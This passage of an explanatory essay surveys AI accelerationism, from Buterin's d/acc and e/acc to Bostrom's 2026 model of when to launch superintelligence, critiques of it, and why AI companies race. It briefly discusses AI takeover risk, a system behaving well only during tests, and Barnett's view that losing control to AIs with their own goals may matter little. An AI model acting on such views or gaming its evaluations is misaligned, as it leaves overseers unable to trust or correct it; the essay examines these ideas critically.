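Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called "My Techno-Optimism". He agreed that most technology has been good for people and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. He made an exception for AI, because it could replace humans as the most intelligent thing on the planet.

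Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The idea is to speed up technologies that make defending easier more than those that make attacking easier. He thinks geography can also favour defence, as when Switzerland's mountains helped its small communities govern themselves by making them hard to conquer. He would like technology to do this for everyone, with clean indoor air and fast vaccines against pandemics, software that is hard to break into, and tools that let crowds of ordinary users check a claim. A world with strong defences would need a powerful government less to keep it safe, so Buterin hopes d/acc will calm both the founders' fear of central control and their opponents' fear of catastrophe.

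Few technologies are purely defensive. A program that finds weak points in software helps whoever uses it first, and defenders have to repair every weak point because an attacker needs only one. Somebody also has to decide what counts as defence, and pay for it when other work is more profitable. Buterin's plan works best against human attackers. He accepts that a superintelligence might get through any defence, and he hopes, like Kurzweil, that people will connect their brains to computers and keep up with it.

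In a January 2025 follow-up, he goes further and suggests that governments should have the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. He proposes this as a last resort, but most followers of e/acc would find it hard to accept in any form.

### Founders, engineers and forums

Many well-known technologists have shown sympathy for e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names Andreessen; Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator; the co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor. Some of them put "e/acc" after their names online. In November 2023 the movement held a party in a San Francisco nightclub, where hundreds of people, mostly young men, danced under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Roose, in *The Automation Race*, called it a coming-out party.

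Not everyone who uses the label has adopted Verdon's physics. The New Atlantis quotes an anonymous follower whose advice is to "just build", whether that means a spaceship or a family. In an informal Twitter poll, followers split about evenly between left and right. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* calls the *Notes* the most interesting of the founding texts, but its author is also a "radical libertarian at heart" who thinks the world needs more libertarianism. The founders deny being against safety research. Bayeslord, who referred to it as reliability engineering, called it "valuable work" but wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose.

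The largest forum for people interested in these subjects is probably r/singularity, on the discussion site Reddit, which had more than three million members by 2025. Its membership is a poor measure of how many people want superintelligence soon. Joining takes one click, many members never come back, and people can join because the subject frightens them or because they support a ban.

Some members of r/singularity thought the forum had become too gloomy and gathered in a much smaller one, r/accelerate, whose moderators exclude "decels", people who want to slow down. Its membership is therefore better evidence of support for speed than r/singularity's. But a member may want superintelligence next year or may only be tired of arguing with pessimists, and people who post every day are probably not typical of those who only read. Neither forum provides evidence about the opinions of people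 who have never visited it.

### What the movement did in 2025 and 2026

Political results are hard to attribute to e/acc because it has no membership list or budget. According to Lê, technologists close to e/acc campaigned for Donald Trump and gave money to support him in 2024. Lê says that Trump, once in office, announced Stargate in return, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. Lê describes Stargate as a joint venture with the government, but the money is supposed to come from OpenAI, SoftBank and other private investors. O'Neill became deputy secretary of health in 2025. Sobchak describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. Andreessen's firm helped fund a campaign against strict AI laws, part of a larger political fight in 2026.

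These people would probably have wanted much the same if nobody had invented e/acc. An investor in AI companies gains from light regulation whether or not he accepts e/acc's ideas about entropy. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that e/acc and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time people give, both put "a thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. That seems about right for many of the investors who support e/acc. It is less convincing for Verdon, who wrote anonymously at first and had little to gain from saying that he felt no allegiance to biology.

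Verdon has since worked on Extropic, a company that designs chips that use the random jitter of electrons to do calculations for AI. In October 2025 it showed its first hardware and claimed, based on simulations, that its design could run certain small AI models on about one ten-thousandth of the energy that a graphics chip needs. If the claim holds up for large models, Extropic will do more than the *Notes* did to bring superintelligence closer.

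Roose reported in 2023 that Land had fallen out of favour after endorsing far-right ideas about race and authoritarianism, but Land has since become a celebrity. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a more recent party in his honour at a San Francisco mansion, which the reporter understood to belong to the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. The musician Grimes came to meet him, and he took questions for about an hour about subjects such as simulation theory and cosmic despair. One guest complained afterwards that Land and his fellow speaker were "always so negative".

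### Are the accelerationists and their opponents one movement?

E/acc began partly as a joke at the expense of effective altruism, many of whose members fear that AI will destroy humanity. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who called e/acc's founders "absolutely bonkers" in 2022, thinks the two sides have more in common than they admit. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through the universe), rationalism (the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly).

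Gebru and Torres made their full case in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). They argue that the seven movements share members, donors and a picture of the future in which AGI lets enhanced or digital people settle the universe. They trace this picture to twentieth-century eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They also argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make AGI seem so important that companies can ignore the harm their products do now. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems for specific tasks, which others can test. The acronym has no letter for e/acc, but Torres has argued that e/acc belongs with the other movements. In Torres's view, e/acc and effective altruism share a basic outlook and disagree about how likely extinction is.

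James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the TESCREAL thesis resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out a long tradition of socialists who also put their hopes in technology. In "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024), the writer Ozy Brennan objected that the label groups people with quite different beliefs. Many effective altruists, for example, give money to prevent malaria and rarely think about digital people.

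The genealogy is mostly accurate. Yudkowsky came out of the Extropians, and Verdon's company has a name that recalls theirs. The genealogy also helps explain how Yudkowsky could change sides by giving up a single premise, since the two sides shared the rest. The link to eugenics is weaker evidence, because an idea can have bad origins and still be right. It is a fairer criticism of successionists who rank beings by intelligence and conclude that the lower ones should give way to the higher.

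People whose ideas have the same origins can still want opposite laws. You couldn't predict how Ruth or Halima would vote from a label that covered both. In Washington the two camps behave like enemies. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accusing groups with ties to effective altruism of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

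Gebru and Torres have stronger evidence for their argument about money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, promised OpenAI $30 million, largely in the hope of making its work safer. Jaan Tallinn, a donor who has worried about extinction for years, led the first large investment in Anthropic. Both companies went on to build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world, so people who feared superintelligence may have done as much to hasten it as effective accelerationists have.

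## Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Andreessen's argument about lives lost to delay works only if the risk from AI is close to zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a case for haste that holds even if the risk is large. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to take the danger from AI seriously, so the case surprised readers he had persuaded. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would give the people now alive the most life to look forward to. He counts only people who already exist, which is a strict form of the person-affecting view. He does not claim that this view is correct or say when superintelligence should arrive, all things considered.

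### Deaths during delay

Like Yudkowsky in 2000, Bostrom starts from the deaths that occur during a delay, which by his figure number 170,000 a day. Yudkowsky believed at the time that any superintelligence would do what is right. Bostrom, however, accepts that it might kill everyone and asks how large that risk must be to justify a delay.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. Opponents of rapid development often compare it instead to Russian roulette, which no sensible person would play even with good odds, but Bostrom thinks this leaves out the fact that the players are already dying. The heart patient may die during the operation or live for many more years, while going without it carries a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. Whether to operate now or wait for a better surgeon depends on how quickly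 surgeons are improving and how long the patient is likely to live without the operation.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone dies if nobody builds it. His answer is true of the eight billion people now alive, but they would die over about a century and leave descendants. If someone builds superintelligence and Yudkowsky is right, humanity ends. In Bostrom's way of counting, the two outcomes differ only in how many years of life each living person loses.

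### Launch now or never

His first model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence today or never to launch it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people of that age in rich countries die each year, and someone who faced the same risk every year would live for about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

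(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version uses hazards. A hazard is the rate at which people die, and if it stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard. The hazard before launch, m₀, is therefore 1/40 a year, and the hazard after a successful launch, m₁, is 1/1400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching gives people more life, adjusted for quality, if

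x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is no better than life now, only longer, the limit is 97.1%. If it is twice as good, the limit is 98.6%. Even if ageing turns out to be hard to treat and people gain only 20 years rather than centuries, so that they have 60 left instead of 40, the limit is 33%, which is still a very large risk. It rises to 67% if those 60 years are twice as good as life now.

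These limits are based on average lifespans. Launching with a 96% risk that everybody dies at once still raises life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but only because people live so long in the other 4% of cases.

### When waiting stops paying

In reality, people can also launch superintelligence later, when safety research has made a good outcome more likely. Anton, the nurse who wanted superintelligence but hoped for ten more years of safety work, had to guess how much would be lost by waiting, and Bostrom's second model gives a figure for that loss.

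Suppose that the risk is now p and that safety research reduces it at a rate k, so that a k of 0.10 removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting for a small fraction of a year, dt, changes a person's expected years of life in three ways:

1. The risk falls by k × p × dt. A successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, so the person gains (k × p × dt) / m₁.
2. The person lives through the wait itself, which adds dt.
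3. The person dies before the launch with probability m₀ × dt, and loses what the launch would have been worth, (1 − p) / m₁.

Waiting pays for as long as the gains exceed the loss. Dividing everything by dt and multiplying by m₁ turns this condition into

k × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p > (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to the value on the right, or now if the risk is already lower.

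With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1400 and k = 0.10, the launch threshold is a risk of about 19%. At that point, waiting another year would cut the risk by almost two percentage points, which adds about 27 years of expected life, and the person would also live through that year. But the 2.5% chance of dying first lowers expected life by about 28 years, so the gain and the loss are equal. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes ln(0.50 / 0.194) / 0.10, or about 9.5 years, to fall to the threshold. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900.

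Bostrom reaches the same rule by another route in his Appendix A. He writes down the expected years of life for a launch at time t:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁

Here p₀ is the risk today. The first term is the life people have before the launch, and the second is the life they can expect afterwards if they are still alive to see it. He sets the slope of E to zero and finds the best launch time:

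t* = (1/k) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

This is the time at which p₀e^(−kt) reaches the threshold above. His table gives 9.4 years for the example because he assumes the risk falls by a tenth over each full year, which makes k about 0.105.

The formula explains why very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With no progress, k is zero and the threshold is 97%, the same as in the now-or-never model. At 1% a year, the threshold is about 69%, so someone facing a 50% risk should launch immediately, because safety improves too slowly to offset the deaths during the wait. When research removes half the risk each year, the threshold is much lower, but a 50% risk falls to it in 3.9 years. At 90% a year, it takes 1.7 years. The long waits come from a high starting risk combined with slow but real progress. A LessWrong reader found that one of these entries in Bostrom's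 table is wrong. A 95% risk that falls by 1% a year calls for a wait of about 31 years, not 14.

How long people would live after a successful launch matters less than one might expect. If it made them immortal, the risk threshold in the main example would be 20% instead of 19%. If it gave them only 60 years, the threshold would be about 7%, and the wait would be about 20 years if the risk started at 50%.

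The result depends heavily on the death rate before launch, and the model sets that rate too high at first, which favours an early launch. A constant hazard of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in the first year. Actual deaths are lower because most people die near the end of their lives, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. If we put the real rate of about 0.8% into the formula and change nothing else, the threshold falls to between 6% and 7%, and the wait from a 50% start is about 20 years. The rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best wait is somewhere between 9.5 and 20 years. That is longer than the "single-digit number of years" that Bostrom describes as typical.

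### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in stages. The table gives his results for four combinations of starting risk and safety progress, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
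| None | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 75.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now | Wait 27.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less and less | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the later it comes. At 3% a year, a year that begins about 23 years from now counts half as much as this one. Many philosophers think this is irrational, but people do seem to be impatient. At this rate, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk of death in the now-or-never model then falls from 97% to 44%. Anyone who discounts the future at this rate, and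 expects a longer life but not a better one, should therefore refuse a 50% risk of death if safety will never improve.

The prospect of better lives favors launching sooner, because people miss out on the improvement each year they wait. If the improvement is large enough, impatience becomes a reason to hurry. But with a discount rate of 3% and safety progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%, because people who died in a failed launch would never get to live it.

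The last row accounts for caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long, which suggests that they value the second half of a long life less than the first. Bostrom represents this with a curve from health economics in which the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and progress is 10% a year, a person with these preferences would still launch when the risk was 21%. However, researchers fitted such curves to choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether people would value a ninth century of life in the same way.

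### The worst off

So far the model treats everyone as an average person, but people have different amounts to lose. Halima may well die during a ten-year wait, while a healthy child will almost certainly live through it. Bostrom concludes that if people consider only their own interests, the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and safe.

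Bostrom also applies prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. If society gives extra weight to the people who gain most from haste, the best launch date is earlier. He argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower that they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

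The conclusion changes if people who have already lived long count as well off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. A launch would then mainly endanger the young, and the best date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a year's life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

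The argument from the worst off also assumes that they would get the treatment. Bostrom assumes that everyone would benefit and sets aside the question of who would actually receive the benefits. Poor people often wait many years for drugs that rich people already have, and the longer they would have to wait for this treatment, the less reason they have to hurry.

### Fast to AGI, then a pause

In the models above, Bostrom assumes that someone could launch a superintelligence today. In a more elaborate version, he divides the future into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers could then study the real system and use its help. In his scenarios, research removes risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, at 25% a year for the next year, at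 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and at 2% a year after that.

The best pause then usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If developers could also build AGI sooner, they often should. Bostrom's motto for building AGI quickly and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 50% and research before AGI removes 5% of that risk a year. The best plan is to build AGI immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch.

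A pause of 1.3 years is exactly as long as the two periods of fast progress combined, and many of Bostrom's other answers (3.6 months, 6.3 years) also fall where he assumed progress would slow. So the model is a clear account of what follows if the fast period is short, but it provides no evidence that the period will be short. Researchers plausibly learn most from the real system, but they may learn less than they hope if the system is clever enough to behave well during tests, or if the company that raced to build it has a rival close behind and feels unable to stop.

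One version of Bostrom's model includes testing. Nobody knows the true risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the risk at the time. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which is better than choosing any date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

Other medical progress would justify a longer pause. In one scenario, where AGI already exists and the risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If doctors had meanwhile cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 years for people who discount the future at only 1.5%. If AI made the world more dangerous before the launch, for instance through new biological weapons, a shorter pause would be better.

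He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret or military programmes, or let computing power pile up so that progress is explosive when it resumes. It might also never end, since each generation of healthy decision-makers could find reasons to put the launch off. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

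### Counting future people

Bostrom is better known for the opposite conclusion. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he took the impersonal view and argued that anyone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should care about safety far more than speed. Delay does lose lives. The stars are burning energy that could support enormous numbers of happy people, so every second of delay in settling the universe loses more potential people than have ever lived. But the universe will remain habitable for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. Extinction loses all of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of that length.

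Bostrom noted in the earlier paper that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, since living people can enjoy the distant future only if they survive to see it. The 2026 paper develops that point, so it doesn't contradict the earlier paper.

The impersonal and person-affecting views can use almost the same formula. On the impersonal view, only a catastrophe that ends humanity loses the future, because if an individual dies before the launch, other people will still live in it. Suppose the risk of such a catastrophe from causes other than AI is b per year. If we also ignore the small loss from starting the future later, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI falls to b / (k + b). If b is 0.1% and k is 0.10 as before, the threshold is about 1%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% is about 39 years. The person-affecting model gave a threshold of 19% and a wait of 9.5 years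 for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked a related question about wealth in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs, and society decides how long to run it. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, society should run AI for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer if humanity survived, but the chance of extinction over that period would be one in three. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%.

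The acceptable risk rises when Jones assumes that AI also reduces deaths. People who are already rich gain little from another car but still want to live, so they will accept much more risk for longer lives than for higher incomes. This supports Bostrom's decision to base his case on medicine, and suggests that Andreessen's argument from growth is much weaker than his argument from lives saved.

### Matthew Barnett's case for acceleration

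Matthew Barnett largely adopts the person-affecting view, which Bostrom explores without adopting. Barnett used to forecast AI progress at the research group Epoch AI, then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He thinks people should usually act for the benefit of the billions who are alive now or soon will be, and should not let speculation about the next million years override those people's interests. Faster AI would bring them cures and wealth sooner, and many of them will die before it arrives if it comes late.

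Barnett also questions whether the impersonal view favours delay. The argument for delay assumes that a future run by AI systems with their own goals would be nearly worthless. Barnett replies that such systems might well have experiences and preferences that matter morally, and that nobody has shown that humans would fill the universe with more happiness than AI systems would. If he is right, losing control to machines would be a much smaller loss than extinction by an asteroid. He also expects AI systems to trade with people and live under shared laws, because that usually takes fewer resources than fighting.

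The reply fairly challenges anyone who claims to care about all happiness equally, whoever has it. But it depends on machines being conscious, which nobody can yet check. The point about speculation is weaker, because the main danger is near-term. If a superintelligence kills everyone in the 2030s, the victims will include most of the people Barnett wants to help. His case, like Andreessen's, therefore requires that risk to be low, whereas Bostrom's calculation allows for a high one. Barnett also has a financial interest in rapid automation, though he held similar views before he started the company.

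### What people want for their children

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, many of the replies were hostile. Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionism, objected that the model counts years of healthy life and little else. He argued that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom answered that the paper does consider families. People's concern for their children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, but their love for their parents and grandparents is a reason to hurry, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. He thought AI might make the world easier to understand, since most people already can't explain how their devices work. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

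The answer about families works only for relatives who are already alive. A woman of 30 may want grandchildren, who would never exist if an early launch failed. Bostrom could count her wish under the person-affecting view, because she already exists. He leaves it out because he measures people's good by the length and quality of their lives, not by whether they get what they want.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and compared the paper's moral outlook to that of a sociopath who would kill others to avoid dying. By the same reasoning, he argued, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. He also suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He was sure they would call it a catastrophe, though by Bostrom's measure nobody would lose any years of life.

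Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on living citizens than on future ones, and often leave future citizens with debts. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates, and to a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. This is good evidence that most people give future generations much less weight than "Astronomical Waste" does. But Habryka needed only to show that people give future generations some weight, and his infertility example makes that hard to deny.

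### The 97% figure

Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills. If so, the now-or-never model implies that a launch is worthwhile even if it is certain to kill 97% of people (or very slightly less), provided the rest get 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. But the original gamble, a 97% chance of killing everyone, seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because failure leaves no survivors to rebuild.

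Bostrom replied that he did not mean the now-or-never model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although the paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He said the figure marks only the point where launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he built the later models because the first one leaves out so much. He added that killing people chosen at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that such a plan would make the lives of those killed and those who survive extremely unequal.

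The distinction between killing and allowing death matters in ordinary morality, but it helps less here than it seems to, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 20% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing something to happen. The reader also pointed out that the timing model still permits large risks. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, launch would come when the risk had fallen to 32%.

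The models also omit outcomes worse than death. One commenter feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep other people in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are likely enough, a failed launch should have a negative value, which lowers the maximum risk of failure at which launching is worthwhile.

### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the people who most influenced his thinking about AI, raises an objection that doesn't depend on the model's numbers. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also doubts that people would give it. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of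 being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this guess.

A heart patient can hear the odds of surgery and refuse it, but a launch would put everyone at risk at once, including healthy people and children. Kulveit had made a similar point on LessWrong, that Bostrom lets a planner rather than the patient decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that one can work out what an operation would do for a patient without claiming the right to decide, and that the analysis might help whoever does decide. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand, since a company could accept every number in the paper and still have no right to gamble with other people's lives.

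Some commenters questioned whether superintelligence is the only treatment for ageing and death. Researchers might slow ageing in other ways, or preserve people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good reason to wait longer. But he thought ageing research had been slow so far, and that few people would choose to be frozen even if it worked.

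### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom ends the paper by denying that it supports any particular policy. Häggström thinks this is a way to avoid responsibility, since Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis and postpone the other. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as if it showed that acceleration is desirable, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. The wording encourages that reading. The abstract says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like undergoing risky surgery, although the title limits the paper to existing people. One version says it is "clear" that reasonably early superintelligence would raise our life expectancy, while the LessWrong version says only "plausible".

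Bostrom told Kulveit that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory gets votes according to how likely it is to be right. The launch date depends heavily on how many votes the other theories get. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the chance of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%.

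## Company leaders and the 2026 dispute over slowing down

Bostrom works out when to launch superintelligence, but in practice a few companies will decide. The heads of four companies have publicly explained why they want very powerful AI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. In 2026 Altman and Amodei also asked for its development to slow down, but the US President refused.

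### Cures and abundance

Amodei has described his hopes in the most detail. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He thinks the work would still take years because cells need time to grow and patients need time to recover. He hopes for cures for most cancers and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan.

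Amodei's motive is partly personal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Altman's promises are broader. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks that with both in abundance and good government, people could in theory have anything else. He also expects the change to feel manageable, because people soon take each new wonder for granted and because an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. The point about the curve holds if the doubling time stays fixed. But in the same post he imagines AI doing ten years of research in a month, and people would find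 it hard to get used to ten years of change every month.

Zuckerberg writes more about who will control superintelligence than about what it will discover. In "Personal Superintelligence", a July 2025 letter that VentureBeat reprinted, he promised everyone a superintelligence of their own, to use for whatever they value. He contrasted this with the aim of rivals who want to automate all valuable work and let people live on the proceeds. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* describes a note in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist now reject that aim too. A month before his letter, Zuckerberg told staff that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained.

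Son is the most eager of the four. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that he thought he had been born to bring about superintelligence. He expected it within about ten years and said it would be 10,000 times smarter than humans, but he did not explain how anyone would measure that. A year later he told them that he wanted SoftBank to become the leading provider of platforms for superintelligence.

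### Starting early in order to go slowly

Hopes like these explain why someone would want superintelligence, but not why they would want it soon. In OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman gave a separate argument for starting early. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive early and for AI to improve slowly after that, and he gave two main reasons.

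Altman argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write rules. If companies release a series of weaker systems, they can learn from each before they build the next.

The other is what researchers call a compute overhang, a stock of chips built up before anyone has written software good enough to exploit it. Suppose an AI researcher needs 1,000 chips to run, and the world has a million suitable chips. If someone writes the software today, 1,000 AI researchers can start work. If nobody writes it for ten years while the number of chips doubles every year, about a million can start on the same day, and an intelligence explosion could be much more abrupt. So it is safer to write the software while chips are scarce.

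But AI companies are helping to cause the buildup of chips. They buy a large share of the most powerful ones, and manufacturers would have made fewer if the companies had waited. Altman has also tried hard to end the chip shortage. In September 2025 he announced that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He could answer that chips already in use are not an overhang, since AI improves gradually as they arrive. But the next big software improvement will still run on all of them at once.

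The argument from practice is better, and Amodei now relies on a version of it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models a "gold mine". Bostrom recommended haste until AGI exists and a pause afterwards for much the same reason. This argument supports haste only up to a point, and someone has to decide when that point has come.

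Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* doubted that OpenAI would ever slow down. It compared Altman's essay to an oil company's promise to deal with climate change later, once the crisis is undeniable, and argued that even an honest oil company might keep waiting for better proof. Altman had written in 2023 that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. In 2026 he said that time might have come.

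### If we don't, someone worse will

In a May 2015 e-mail, later made public in Musk's lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Musk, who had quarrelled with Google's Larry Page about whether humans should stay in charge, agreed, and they helped to found OpenAI that December. Amodei later joined the company. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left to do things their own way at Anthropic because they did not think OpenAI's leaders took their concerns seriously.

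The same argument helped create two of the leading AI companies. Each group of founders may have been right about the people they distrusted, but every new company hires researchers, buys chips and gives the others a reason to hurry.

Amodei applies the argument to countries too. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", by which he mainly means China. In Semafor's summary of his January 2026 essay, he advises democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. This is a reason to keep a lead, not to go at full speed, because a country a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead.

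People disagree about how long the United States could slow down before losing its lead to China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is so far behind that the United States would keep its lead through a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials are more worried, because Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap.

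### Why two cautious companies might race

The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline is a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each result is for A, then for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Neither has to be reckless or greedy for this to happen. A's leaders might give losing a low score because they believe B would handle superintelligence badly.

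Now suppose that A's leaders are more afraid of their own technology. They think that racing alone is worth only 2, because a company that wins in a hurry may lose control of what it builds. If they expect B to slow, they should slow too. If they expect B to race, they should still race. Let q be the probability that B slows. Slowing is then worth 3q to A on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), which is q + 1. Slowing is better when

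3q > q + 1

or when q is above one half. Two companies like this could both slow down if each could see what the other was doing.

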